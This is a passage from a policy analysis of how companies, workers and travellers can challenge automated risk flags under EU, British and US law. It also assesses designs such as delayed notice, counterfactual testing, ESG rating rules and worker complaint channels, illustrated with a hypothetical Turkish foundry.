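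Companies have to rely on older law, mainly defamation. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the credit-reporting company had told five subscribers that a Vermont building firm was bankrupt. A teenage employee had mistakenly attributed a former Greenmoss worker's bankruptcy to the firm. The builder's president found out the same day only because his bank mentioned the report during a loan discussion. Dun & Bradstreet corrected the report about a week later but would not tell him who had received it. The firm sued and won $350,000 from a jury, and the Supreme Court upheld the award.

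Tarvena would have a harder case. Many states protect reports that a company sends in good faith to subscribers with a proper interest in them, so an honest mistake may not make the vendor liable. The aluminium flag may also contain nothing false, since the trader does buy from the Xinjiang smelter and Tarvena does buy from the trader. The vendor could defend the word "high" as an opinion about those facts. Defamation law suits a firm that can point to a false statement, such as one that confuses it with Tarvina.

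### Scores inside the US government

A company that wants to challenge CBP's own score faces a further barrier, because a score that merely leads an officer to open a container is unlikely to count as a final decision. Foreign companies may sue over final decisions, and Camel Group and Kingtom could do so because each had one to challenge. The foundry could request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which is open to foreigners and companies, but agencies may withhold law-enforcement techniques and other firms' trade secrets.

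The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has told agencies to offer more than this. Its rule covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), agencies must test these systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, build in safeguards and provide a consistent appeal process. They had to stop using any that did not comply by 3 April 2026. But the rule is an instruction to agencies, so a target could not easily enforce it in court, and its appeal requirement is for affected individuals.

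Whether the rule covers a tool depends largely on the phrase "principal basis". Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* examined how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the same phrase in an earlier version of the rule. The department often seemed to conclude that a tool did not affect rights if a person reviewed its output. For example, it left out a CBP system that picks out people near the border, because an agent checks the result before acting, even though the system is meant to show agents whom to stop. By the same reasoning, a tool that only selects shipments for officers to examine could fall entirely outside the rule.

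New America found that none of the uses in DHS's 2024 inventory offered people a way to contest a decision. DHS published a fuller version in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. It lists more than 50 high-impact uses, and FedScoop reports that the department had generally filled in the sections on managing their risks.

One of them is Answer Engine, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, which checks airline passengers. In the new inventory, DHS raised the tool to high-impact status, reported that it had gone live on 11 June, and entered "not applicable" for an appeal process. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that the tool could lead officers to stop someone from travelling or detain them. The "not applicable" entry is hard to reconcile with the high-impact status, which applies only if a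 tool's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. DHS may have thought there was nothing to appeal because officers make the decisions.

CBP, by contrast, reclassified an identity app for travellers from high-impact to lower risk, and deleted its descriptions of the app's safeguards without explaining why. An agency can therefore avoid the duty to offer appeals by reclassifying a system. DHS separately runs a redress programme for travellers whom officers repeatedly stop, often because they share a name with someone on a watch list. Foreigners can apply, but the programme doesn't cover shipments or suppliers.

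### Regions and workers

None of these laws lets a region bring a complaint. A European vendor's grade for a district contains no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to it, even if many people lose their jobs because of it. Campaign groups can bring some GDPR complaints on behalf of individuals, but each case still needs someone whose own data the company used. Under the American standing test, a resident would have to trace a personal loss to the grade, which is hard because buyers who leave a district seldom disclose which dashboard they used.

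Workers have rights when a flag names them. A Nepali cleaner in Hamburg who sends money home has the same GDPR rights as any other bank customer. If an employer in the EU rejects her because recruitment software ranked her too low, Article 86 of the AI Act should entitle her to an explanation once the postponed rules apply. But if a flag leads a customer to drop the factory where she works and she loses her job, the decision was legally about her employer rather than her.

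Counting Uyghur names on a staff list is different because it reveals each worker's ethnicity. A client in the EU that did this would be using sensitive data, which the GDPR generally forbids without a specific justification. The worker could in principle complain from Shanghai, but she would have to know that a company in Europe had her employer's staff list, and she might have good reasons not to draw attention to herself.

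| Target | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer (a person) | Can see and correct data; can contest solely automated decisions; from July 2027 can challenge a bank's decision even after human review, except on suspicion reports | Can see and correct data; can contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement | Can dispute alerts in credit reports; can seek damages in federal court if a false alert reached a business; rights against separate databases unclear |
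| Foreign supplier (a firm) | No data protection rights; its owners and directors can use theirs against vendors in the EU | No data protection rights; can sue for libel if it can prove a false statement | No credit-reporting rights; can sue for defamation; can challenge a published listing but probably not an internal score |
| Region | None | None | None |
| Migrant worker | Same data rights as a citizen when the flag is about the worker; none when it is about the employer | Same as in the EU, under the looser British rules | Can dispute credit reports whatever their nationality; can use the travel redress programme; none when the flag is about the employer |

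## Objections to letting targets reply, and designs that try to meet them

Many of the gaps in these laws are deliberate. Lawmakers keep suspicion reports secret and leave fraud detection off the AI Act's high-risk list partly because a guilty target can misuse what it learns about its own flag. The harm depends on the kind of flag and how much the target sees. Officials, courts and researchers have found several ways to let innocent targets reply without helping guilty ones much.

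### Notice warns criminals

A bank that tells a customer it suspects him of money laundering could give him time to empty the account, destroy his records and warn his partners before the police have a warrant. American law therefore forbids a bank that has filed a suspicious activity report from telling anyone involved in the transaction about it. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued by FinCEN and four banking regulators, adds that disclosure could discourage banks from reporting and endanger those who file.

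Banks usually stay silent, but the ban covers only the report and anything that would reveal its existence, not the facts behind it. According to FinCEN, a bank may ask a customer what a payment is for or who is at the other end of a transfer, and may tell customers that it is closing their accounts over suspected fraud. This is lawful even if a customer could guess from the facts that a report exists.

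FinCEN allows these conversations but does not require them, and a bank can avoid the risk of saying too much by staying silent. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should make explanations mandatory.

The objection has little force against telling Tarvena about a name match. The sanctions list is public, so Tarvina already knows it is listed, and OFAC allows banks to tell customers that their funds have been blocked. Notice is also less dangerous once the client has acted. A launderer whose account is frozen knows something is wrong and can't move the money, although the bank may still need to hide which payment gave him away.

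When secrecy matters, the target can be notified later. American wiretap law generally requires a judge to ensure that the people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days of its end, unless the government shows good cause for waiting. A similar rule for risk flags might let a client act at once, give the police 60 days to investigate, and then require notice unless an outside official extends the delay. If the client or the agency could extend it alone, the target might never be told.

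Britain has tried to combine notice and secrecy in one rule. For accounts opened since 28 April 2026, a bank must normally give 90 days' notice of closure and a specific explanation, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). It must also tell the customer about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. But the bank can depart from these requirements if it has reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime. The draft had a stricter test, reasonable belief, but HM Treasury relaxed it after the industry objected. A bank also doesn't have to give notice when it can't complete its customer checks or, according to TLT's *Legislative changes impacting payment account terms and processes*, when immigration law requires the closure.

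An innocent customer whose payments do look suspicious may therefore get no notice, although this customer most needs to reply. Still, the ombudsman upheld 36 percent of complaints about closed accounts, up from about 27 percent, according to Grampian Online's *Debanking complaints surge 44% as businesses hit by account closures*. In some of the upheld cases, the bank may have been right to close the account but handled the closure badly.

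### Reasons expose informants

The government had good reason to hide the informant's identity in Ninestar's case. If the informant had described one dormitory on one night, disclosing that account might have let the company's managers work out who was there. A person in China who helps American officials against a state labour programme could go to prison, and other witnesses would then stay silent.

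An agency can often summarise an accusation without revealing its source. Suppose a night guard reports that managers locked a dormitory on 3 March. The agency could tell the firm that managers restricted workers' movements at that site in early spring. The firm could answer with gate records and worker interviews, but would have trouble identifying the guard. Such a summary protects the source less well in a workshop with six employees.

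A lawyer with security clearance can also see the evidence on the target's behalf. Britain has used such special advocates since the late 1990s, mainly in deportation and terrorism cases. An advocate reads the secret file, challenges it before the judge and argues for more disclosure, but after seeing the file generally needs permission to discuss the case with the client. Camel Group's lawyers worked under a similar limit. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detained suspects must know enough about the accusations to give their advocates useful instructions. The government therefore still has to provide a summary, but the advocate can check whether it is fair.

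### What American travellers can correct without being told

The US travellers' redress programme lets people challenge their inclusion on a list, though the government will not normally confirm that they are on it. *Terrorist Watchlist*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent the programme about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the terrorist watchlist. Many of the rest came from people officers had picked at random for extra screening.

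| Outcome of the watchlist inquiries | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 | 3% |

Of the 268 people who were on the list, 97 (36 percent) came off it or moved to a less restrictive part. As with the UN Ombudsperson's cases, that share isn't the error rate of the whole list.

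The programme suits cases of mistaken identity. The traveller supplies identifying details, and officials compare them with the secret record. If the traveller is not the person on the watchlist, airport security adds the traveller to a cleared list, and the programme can issue a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights. The traveller learns nothing about the person on the watchlist. Banks could do the same for Tarvena by recording its registration number as cleared and checking for it in later payments.

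People on the list have a harder time getting redress. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* finds that the department generally does not tell travellers why officers gave them extra screening, even during redress. Those barred from flying can ask for confirmation of their status and, where possible, reasons, then submit evidence and appeal to the head of the Transportation Security Administration. In the period GAO studied, nine people asked for more information. One was moved to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. GAO recommended overall time limits for redress, but by August 2025 agencies had carried out only one of its 24 recommendations on the watchlist.

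### Disclosure teaches evasion

A smuggler who learns that one port raises his risk score can send the next shipment through another. Stewart's proposal, published in March 2026, would let targets test a decision without seeing how the model works. He calls this counterfactual interrogation.

The proposal would apply to serious decisions in which an algorithm played a material part. The target would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of its own case. For each version it would see the score, a confidence interval (a range showing how uncertain the score is) and its percentile rank. It would not see the model's internal workings, the training data or anyone else's case. The company would have to use the version of the model that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the target.

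Stewart suggests four grounds for appeal:

- The altered case gets a different outcome.
- Its rank moves by more than 15 percentile points.
- Its rank moves by more than 5 points when the original was within 10 points of the threshold.
- At least three alterations suggest the same known kind of discrimination.

The company would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically lose. Stewart offers the numbers as starting points for regulators, and the scheme is still a proposal.

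The Uyghur family with the fabric shop in Istanbul could benefit most from a design that lets targets choose which changes to test. Suppose their shop scores 0.7 and a client drops suppliers that score above 0.5. The family replaces the owners' names with common Turkish ones, and the score falls to 0.2. The client could no longer avoid discussing the names by telling the family that a longer trading history would have helped.

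The confidence interval may also be useful. Huang and Grote point out that information about a model's uncertainty can help make the case for overturning a decision, although it does not explain the decision. If Tarvena scores 0.32 against a threshold of 0.3, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6, Tarvena has a good argument for a closer look.

Stewart argues that 50 attempts are too few for evaders to map a model that uses 10 to 50 features. He adds that civil rights groups have tested landlords with paired applications since 1968 without the predicted gaming. But a sanctioned company trying to avoid a name match needs only one spelling that works. Suppose Tarvina tests the name "Tarvenna". The two names score 0.75 under edit distance, below a threshold of 0.85, and 0.92 under Jaro-Winkler, above it. Tarvina would learn from one test both which formula the bank uses and whether the new name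 gets through.

Stewart accepts that fraud detection and national security need tighter limits. In these fields, a licensed representative would run the tests, pass on only what matters for the appeal, and face professional penalties for misuse. Regulators could also do the testing, or a neutral third party could hold the results. He concedes that these arrangements would be complicated to set up. Secrecy may protect less than vendors think, since anyone can already try spellings in OFAC's free search tool. However, the tool doesn't reveal a particular bank's settings.

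Random audits make leaked rules less valuable, and they also find offenders the model would miss, as in the customs experiments. Suppose an agency inspects 100 of every 1,000 shipments, choosing 90 by score and 10 at random from the rest. A smuggler who knows the scoring rule well enough to avoid selection by score still faces a 1.1 percent chance of inspection per shipment. Over 60 shipments, the chance of at least one inspection is about 48 percent.

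### Europe's ESG ratings: data without the formula

The European Union's regulation on ESG ratings gives rated companies access to their data while letting rating vendors keep their trade secrets. These ratings, used mainly by investors, grade a company's environmental, social and governance record. The regulation has applied since 2 July 2026, according to Matheson's *ESG Ratings Regulation* (2025).

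A provider must notify the company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating, so the company can point out factual errors. On request, the company gets the data about itself free of charge. The provider must keep records for five years in enough detail for someone to reproduce the rating. Companies can complain about the data, how the provider applied its method, or whether the rating represents them fairly. Staff who helped determine the rating can't handle the complaint.

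Companies get very little time to respond. *Scope of two working day notification period* (2026), from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that the two days cover only the notice and the company's request for its data. The provider can allow extra time for checking but doesn't have to wait for comments. If a provider writes to Tarvena on a Thursday afternoon and Tarvena asks for its data on Monday, the provider may publish on Tuesday, before anyone at the foundry has opened the file. The notice rule also applies only to the first rating, so a later downgrade could come without warning. Small EU providers that register under a temporary regime are exempt from the notice and complaint rules for up to three years.

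It is too early to judge the results. OneStop ESG noted in September that the rules were two months old and that existing providers had until 2 November to submit full applications. Detailed rules on what providers must disclose were in force by late July, according to Arendt's *Regulation on ESG rating providers*. No count of corrected errors has been found.

It is also unclear whether the regulation will help Tarvena with its forced-labour score. It covers companies that never asked for a rating, but probably not vendors that sell only raw data or name matches. Still, ESG providers now have to contact the firms they score, which counters the claim that vendors cannot do so. A similar rule for supplier scores would need to give firms at least a couple of weeks to reply, counted from when they receive their data.

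### Too many flags for hearings

A vendor with millions of profiles cannot hold a hearing about each one, but experience with similar rights suggests that most people would not ask for one. Stewart estimates that American consumers file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, or one for every 25 people with active credit, and that each costs $5 to $10 to handle. Europeans make two to five requests for their own data per 1,000 people each year. If a vendor had 5 million profiles, and 4 percent of the targets disputed theirs, it would pay $2 million a year at $10 per dispute.

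Checking where a foundry's aluminium came from costs far more than $10, so clients should save a full review for flags that are about to cause a serious loss. For comparison, HM Treasury expects the British rule on account closures to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years, or about £7.6 million a year for the whole industry.

Outside review is slower and more expensive. *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service closed 51 percent of cases within three months of starting an investigation and upheld 26 percent of complaints that quarter. These figures cover all kinds of financial complaint. A small firm with a frozen payment could run out of money in three months, so an outside body can't be the only remedy.

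Fees can discourage weak complaints and careless flags. A bank pays the ombudsman £650 per case after three complaints, and a professional representative pays £250 per case after the first ten in a year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*. The share of complaints withdrawn or abandoned fell from nearly a third to 19 percent after these and other changes. If one wrong flag in 100 led to a £650 fee, the fee would add £6.50 to the average cost of a wrong flag, which would barely raise the client's threshold. The fee is a stronger incentive to settle a complaint than to avoid the error.

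### Guilty firms forge papers

Of the 100 foundries with the same recorded features as Tarvena, 40 use Xinjiang metal. If the other 60 all send genuine mill certificates and 30 of the 40 send forgeries, a client that accepts every certificate keeps 90 foundries. The share using Xinjiang metal falls only from 40% to a third, so the client has learned very little.

Now suppose the client picks one certificate at random from each file and asks the smelter that supposedly issued it to confirm it. If this exposes nine forgeries in ten, the client keeps 63 foundries, 60 of them honest and three guilty. Dropping all 100 would have removed those three, but also the 60 honest ones.

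Some fraud involves genuine documents. A foundry might buy a little certified Norwegian metal and show its certificates for goods cast from something else. A reviewer can compare quantities, since a foundry that bought 400 tonnes of certified ingots can't have used them to cast 600 tonnes of housings. This catches crude substitution but not a firm that also falsifies its sales records.

Targets who reply with forged documents should also face consequences. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, runs a database in which banks place markers against people they think have committed fraud, and other firms check it. *DRN-6094969*, a published decision of the Financial Ombudsman Service, concerns a man who complained that Halifax had given him a marker for false documents in connection with a mortgage. The ombudsman's investigator did not recommend upholding the complaint. A false reply to a risk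 flag could have similar consequences, provided that the client distinguishes a forgery from a mistranslated date or a missing page.

### Coerced workers cannot speak freely

If an employer receives the notice and writes the reply, its workers may have no say or may have to repeat the employer's story. The ESG regulation lets outsiders raise concerns with a provider if they give their names and positions, and the provider should try to reply within 30 working days. A worker whose employer has taken her passport probably can't safely identify herself, though a trade union can.

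A safer channel lets workers report to a body that the employer neither pays nor controls. One example is the Fair Food Program, which the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, started in Florida's tomato fields. An independent council audits farms and runs a 24-hour complaint line. Large buyers, including Walmart and McDonald's, have agreed to stop buying from farms that the programme suspends. Workers therefore have reason to call, because a complaint can lose a farm its customers. The council reports that it resolves most complaints within a month.

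A similar system helped end an American import ban. In 2021 a supervisor at Natchi Apparel, a clothing factory in Tamil Nadu, India, killed a young worker, Jeyasre Kathiravel, after she had endured months of harassment. In 2022 a women-led union, the factory's owner and several clothing brands signed binding agreements under which trained workers on the factory floor help others raise grievances. Workers raised 185 grievances in the first year, and the parties resolved almost all of them. CBP banned the factory's goods in July 2022 and lifted the ban about six weeks later.

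Workers also report more when nobody can identify who complained. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a phone survey of workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the software recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint no longer proved that the worker had made one. This raised reports of physical harassment by 290 percent, sexual harassment by 271 percent and threats by 45 percent.

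The true rate can still be calculated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers report abuse, and the software turns 20 percent of the other 900 answers into complaints. The record then shows 280 complaints, or 28 percent. Subtracting the 20 percent and dividing by the remaining 80 percent gives (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, which is the true 10 percent. Inspectors can similarly hide which factory drew a complaint by also visiting several others chosen at random.

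These methods work only if workers can answer a phone in private and an independent body can act. Neither condition holds in Xinjiang. Officials there could forbid the survey or tell everyone what to answer, and no statistical technique can correct for that.

### Corrections that reach every client, and flags that expire

A target that wins its case also needs the correction to reach everyone who has the flag. American credit law provides for this in a limited way. After an agency deletes a disputed entry, the consumer can ask it to notify businesses that received the report in the past six months, or employers that received it in the past two years. A compliance vendor could log which clients opened a profile or received an alert and notify them automatically, without having to tell the target who they were.

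Cifas shows how correction works in a shared database. More than 444,000 cases went into it in 2025, according to Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud*. A person who objects to a marker first complains to the firm that filed it, after which Cifas will carry out an independent review. A firm needs reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed or attempted a financial crime, and its evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". These rules are stricter than those for a typical risk score, but published complaints show several weaknesses:

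- In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5623832*, a woman said she could offer no evidence against her marker because she did not know the reasons for it.
- In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5574264*, a bank admitted that it had filed a marker by mistake. The marker stayed in the database for 64 days.
- In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5827642*, a marker against a man who had been about 18 came off before its six years were up, probably because Cifas had changed its retention periods. A second database, National Hunter, still held its own entry on him.

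A time limit on flags helps targets who never learn of them, and might have spared the Finsbury Park Mosque an outdated terrorism label. But Merrill Lynch's low-scoring alerts also expired, unread. A vendor could instead set a date for someone to recheck each flag and remove it unless the evidence still supports it. Flags based on one newspaper article might need a recheck after a year, while those based on a government listing would stay as long as the listing is in force.

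### What makes an appeal worth using

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises an experiment on loan decisions that Mireia Yurrita and colleagues published in 2023. Participants thought the procedure fairer when applicants could contest the result, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. The experiment measured opinions about fairness, so it can't show whether appeals correct mistakes. No published experiment seems to have compared appeal procedures for flagged suppliers.

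*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets out conditions for a credible appeal. The reviewer must be impartial, work to set deadlines and have a guaranteed right to see the record. The company must not be able to choose which appeals to hear, and the person must be able to take the case to an outside body. The paper warns that otherwise people learn that process is "a performance".

### Tarvena's two cases

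These designs can be combined into a procedure for Tarvena, though no law requires most of it. The frozen payment is the simpler problem. On day 0, the Ohio company's bank holds the payment and asks Tarvena, through the Ohio company, for its registration number, address and owners. Tarvena sends an extract from the Turkish trade register by day 3. On day 5, a second analyst compares it with Tarvina's listing, releases the money and records Tarvena's registration number as cleared. The clearance ends if Tarvina's listing changes, so that the bank checks any new alias or address. The bank reveals nothing about its matching formula.

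The aluminium flag takes longer. Suppose the vendor has wrongly recorded the Xinjiang smelter as Tarvena's direct supplier.

| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vendor | Tells the Ohio company that Tarvena's score is 0.7, above its threshold of 0.3 |
| 3 | Ohio company | Pauses the next order and tells Tarvena what the suspicion is and how to reply |
| 10 | Vendor | Sends Tarvena the data it holds on the foundry, free of charge |
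| 30 | Tarvena and its trader | Send purchase records, furnace logs and mill certificates |
| 40 | Independent reviewer | Checks a sample of certificates with the Norwegian smelter and compares quantities |
| 45 | Ohio company's compliance officer | Decides and gives written reasons |
| 50 | Vendor | Corrects the record and notifies every client that received the flag |
| 75 | Outside panel | Decides any appeal |

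The trader sends its records only to the reviewer, who tells the Ohio company whether the metal matches but not which other smelters the trader uses. The trader therefore need not fear that Tarvena will start buying directly from the trader's sources. The compliance officer must not work in purchasing or be the person who decided to pause the order. Once the vendor corrects the link, the score drops to 0.2, and the furnace logs are a further reason to keep Tarvena. If the officer still refuses, Tarvena can appeal to the panel, which clients and vendors fund through case fees.

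### Where Tarvena would still lose

The procedure starts only if the purchasing manager admits that the flag influenced her. She can place the order elsewhere and say that the other foundry was cheaper. An auditor could compare the vendor's alerts with changes in the company's orders, but a single lost order would not prove that the flag was the reason.

Tarvena also loses if the trader refuses to cooperate or never recorded which smelter's ingots it sent to Izmir. Tarvena could switch traders and win next year's order, but it would still lose this year's.

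If some of the metal did come from Xinjiang, the foundry would lose even if all the smelter's workers had chosen to work there, because no reviewer could confirm that they had.

If CBP stopped a shipment, it would not wait for the procedure. The 30-day deadline would pass before the reviewer reported on day 40, and only the Ohio company could ask for an extension. If the suspicion came from an informant or from data that CBP keeps secret, the foundry might answer the wrong question. An advocate with security clearance could help, but American customs law does not provide one.

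Cost can stop a small supplier from contesting a flag even when its evidence is good. If the reviewer charges $5,000 and the order would earn Tarvena $3,000, it makes sense for the foundry to give up unless somebody else pays or it expects more orders.

Finally, a vendor might give every foundry in Izmir a high score because metal from Xinjiang passes through the city's port. Tarvena could use the procedure to show that it is an exception. A neighbouring workshop with 12 employees, no export manager and nobody who reads English might not understand what the notice is, and so would not have replied by day 30.
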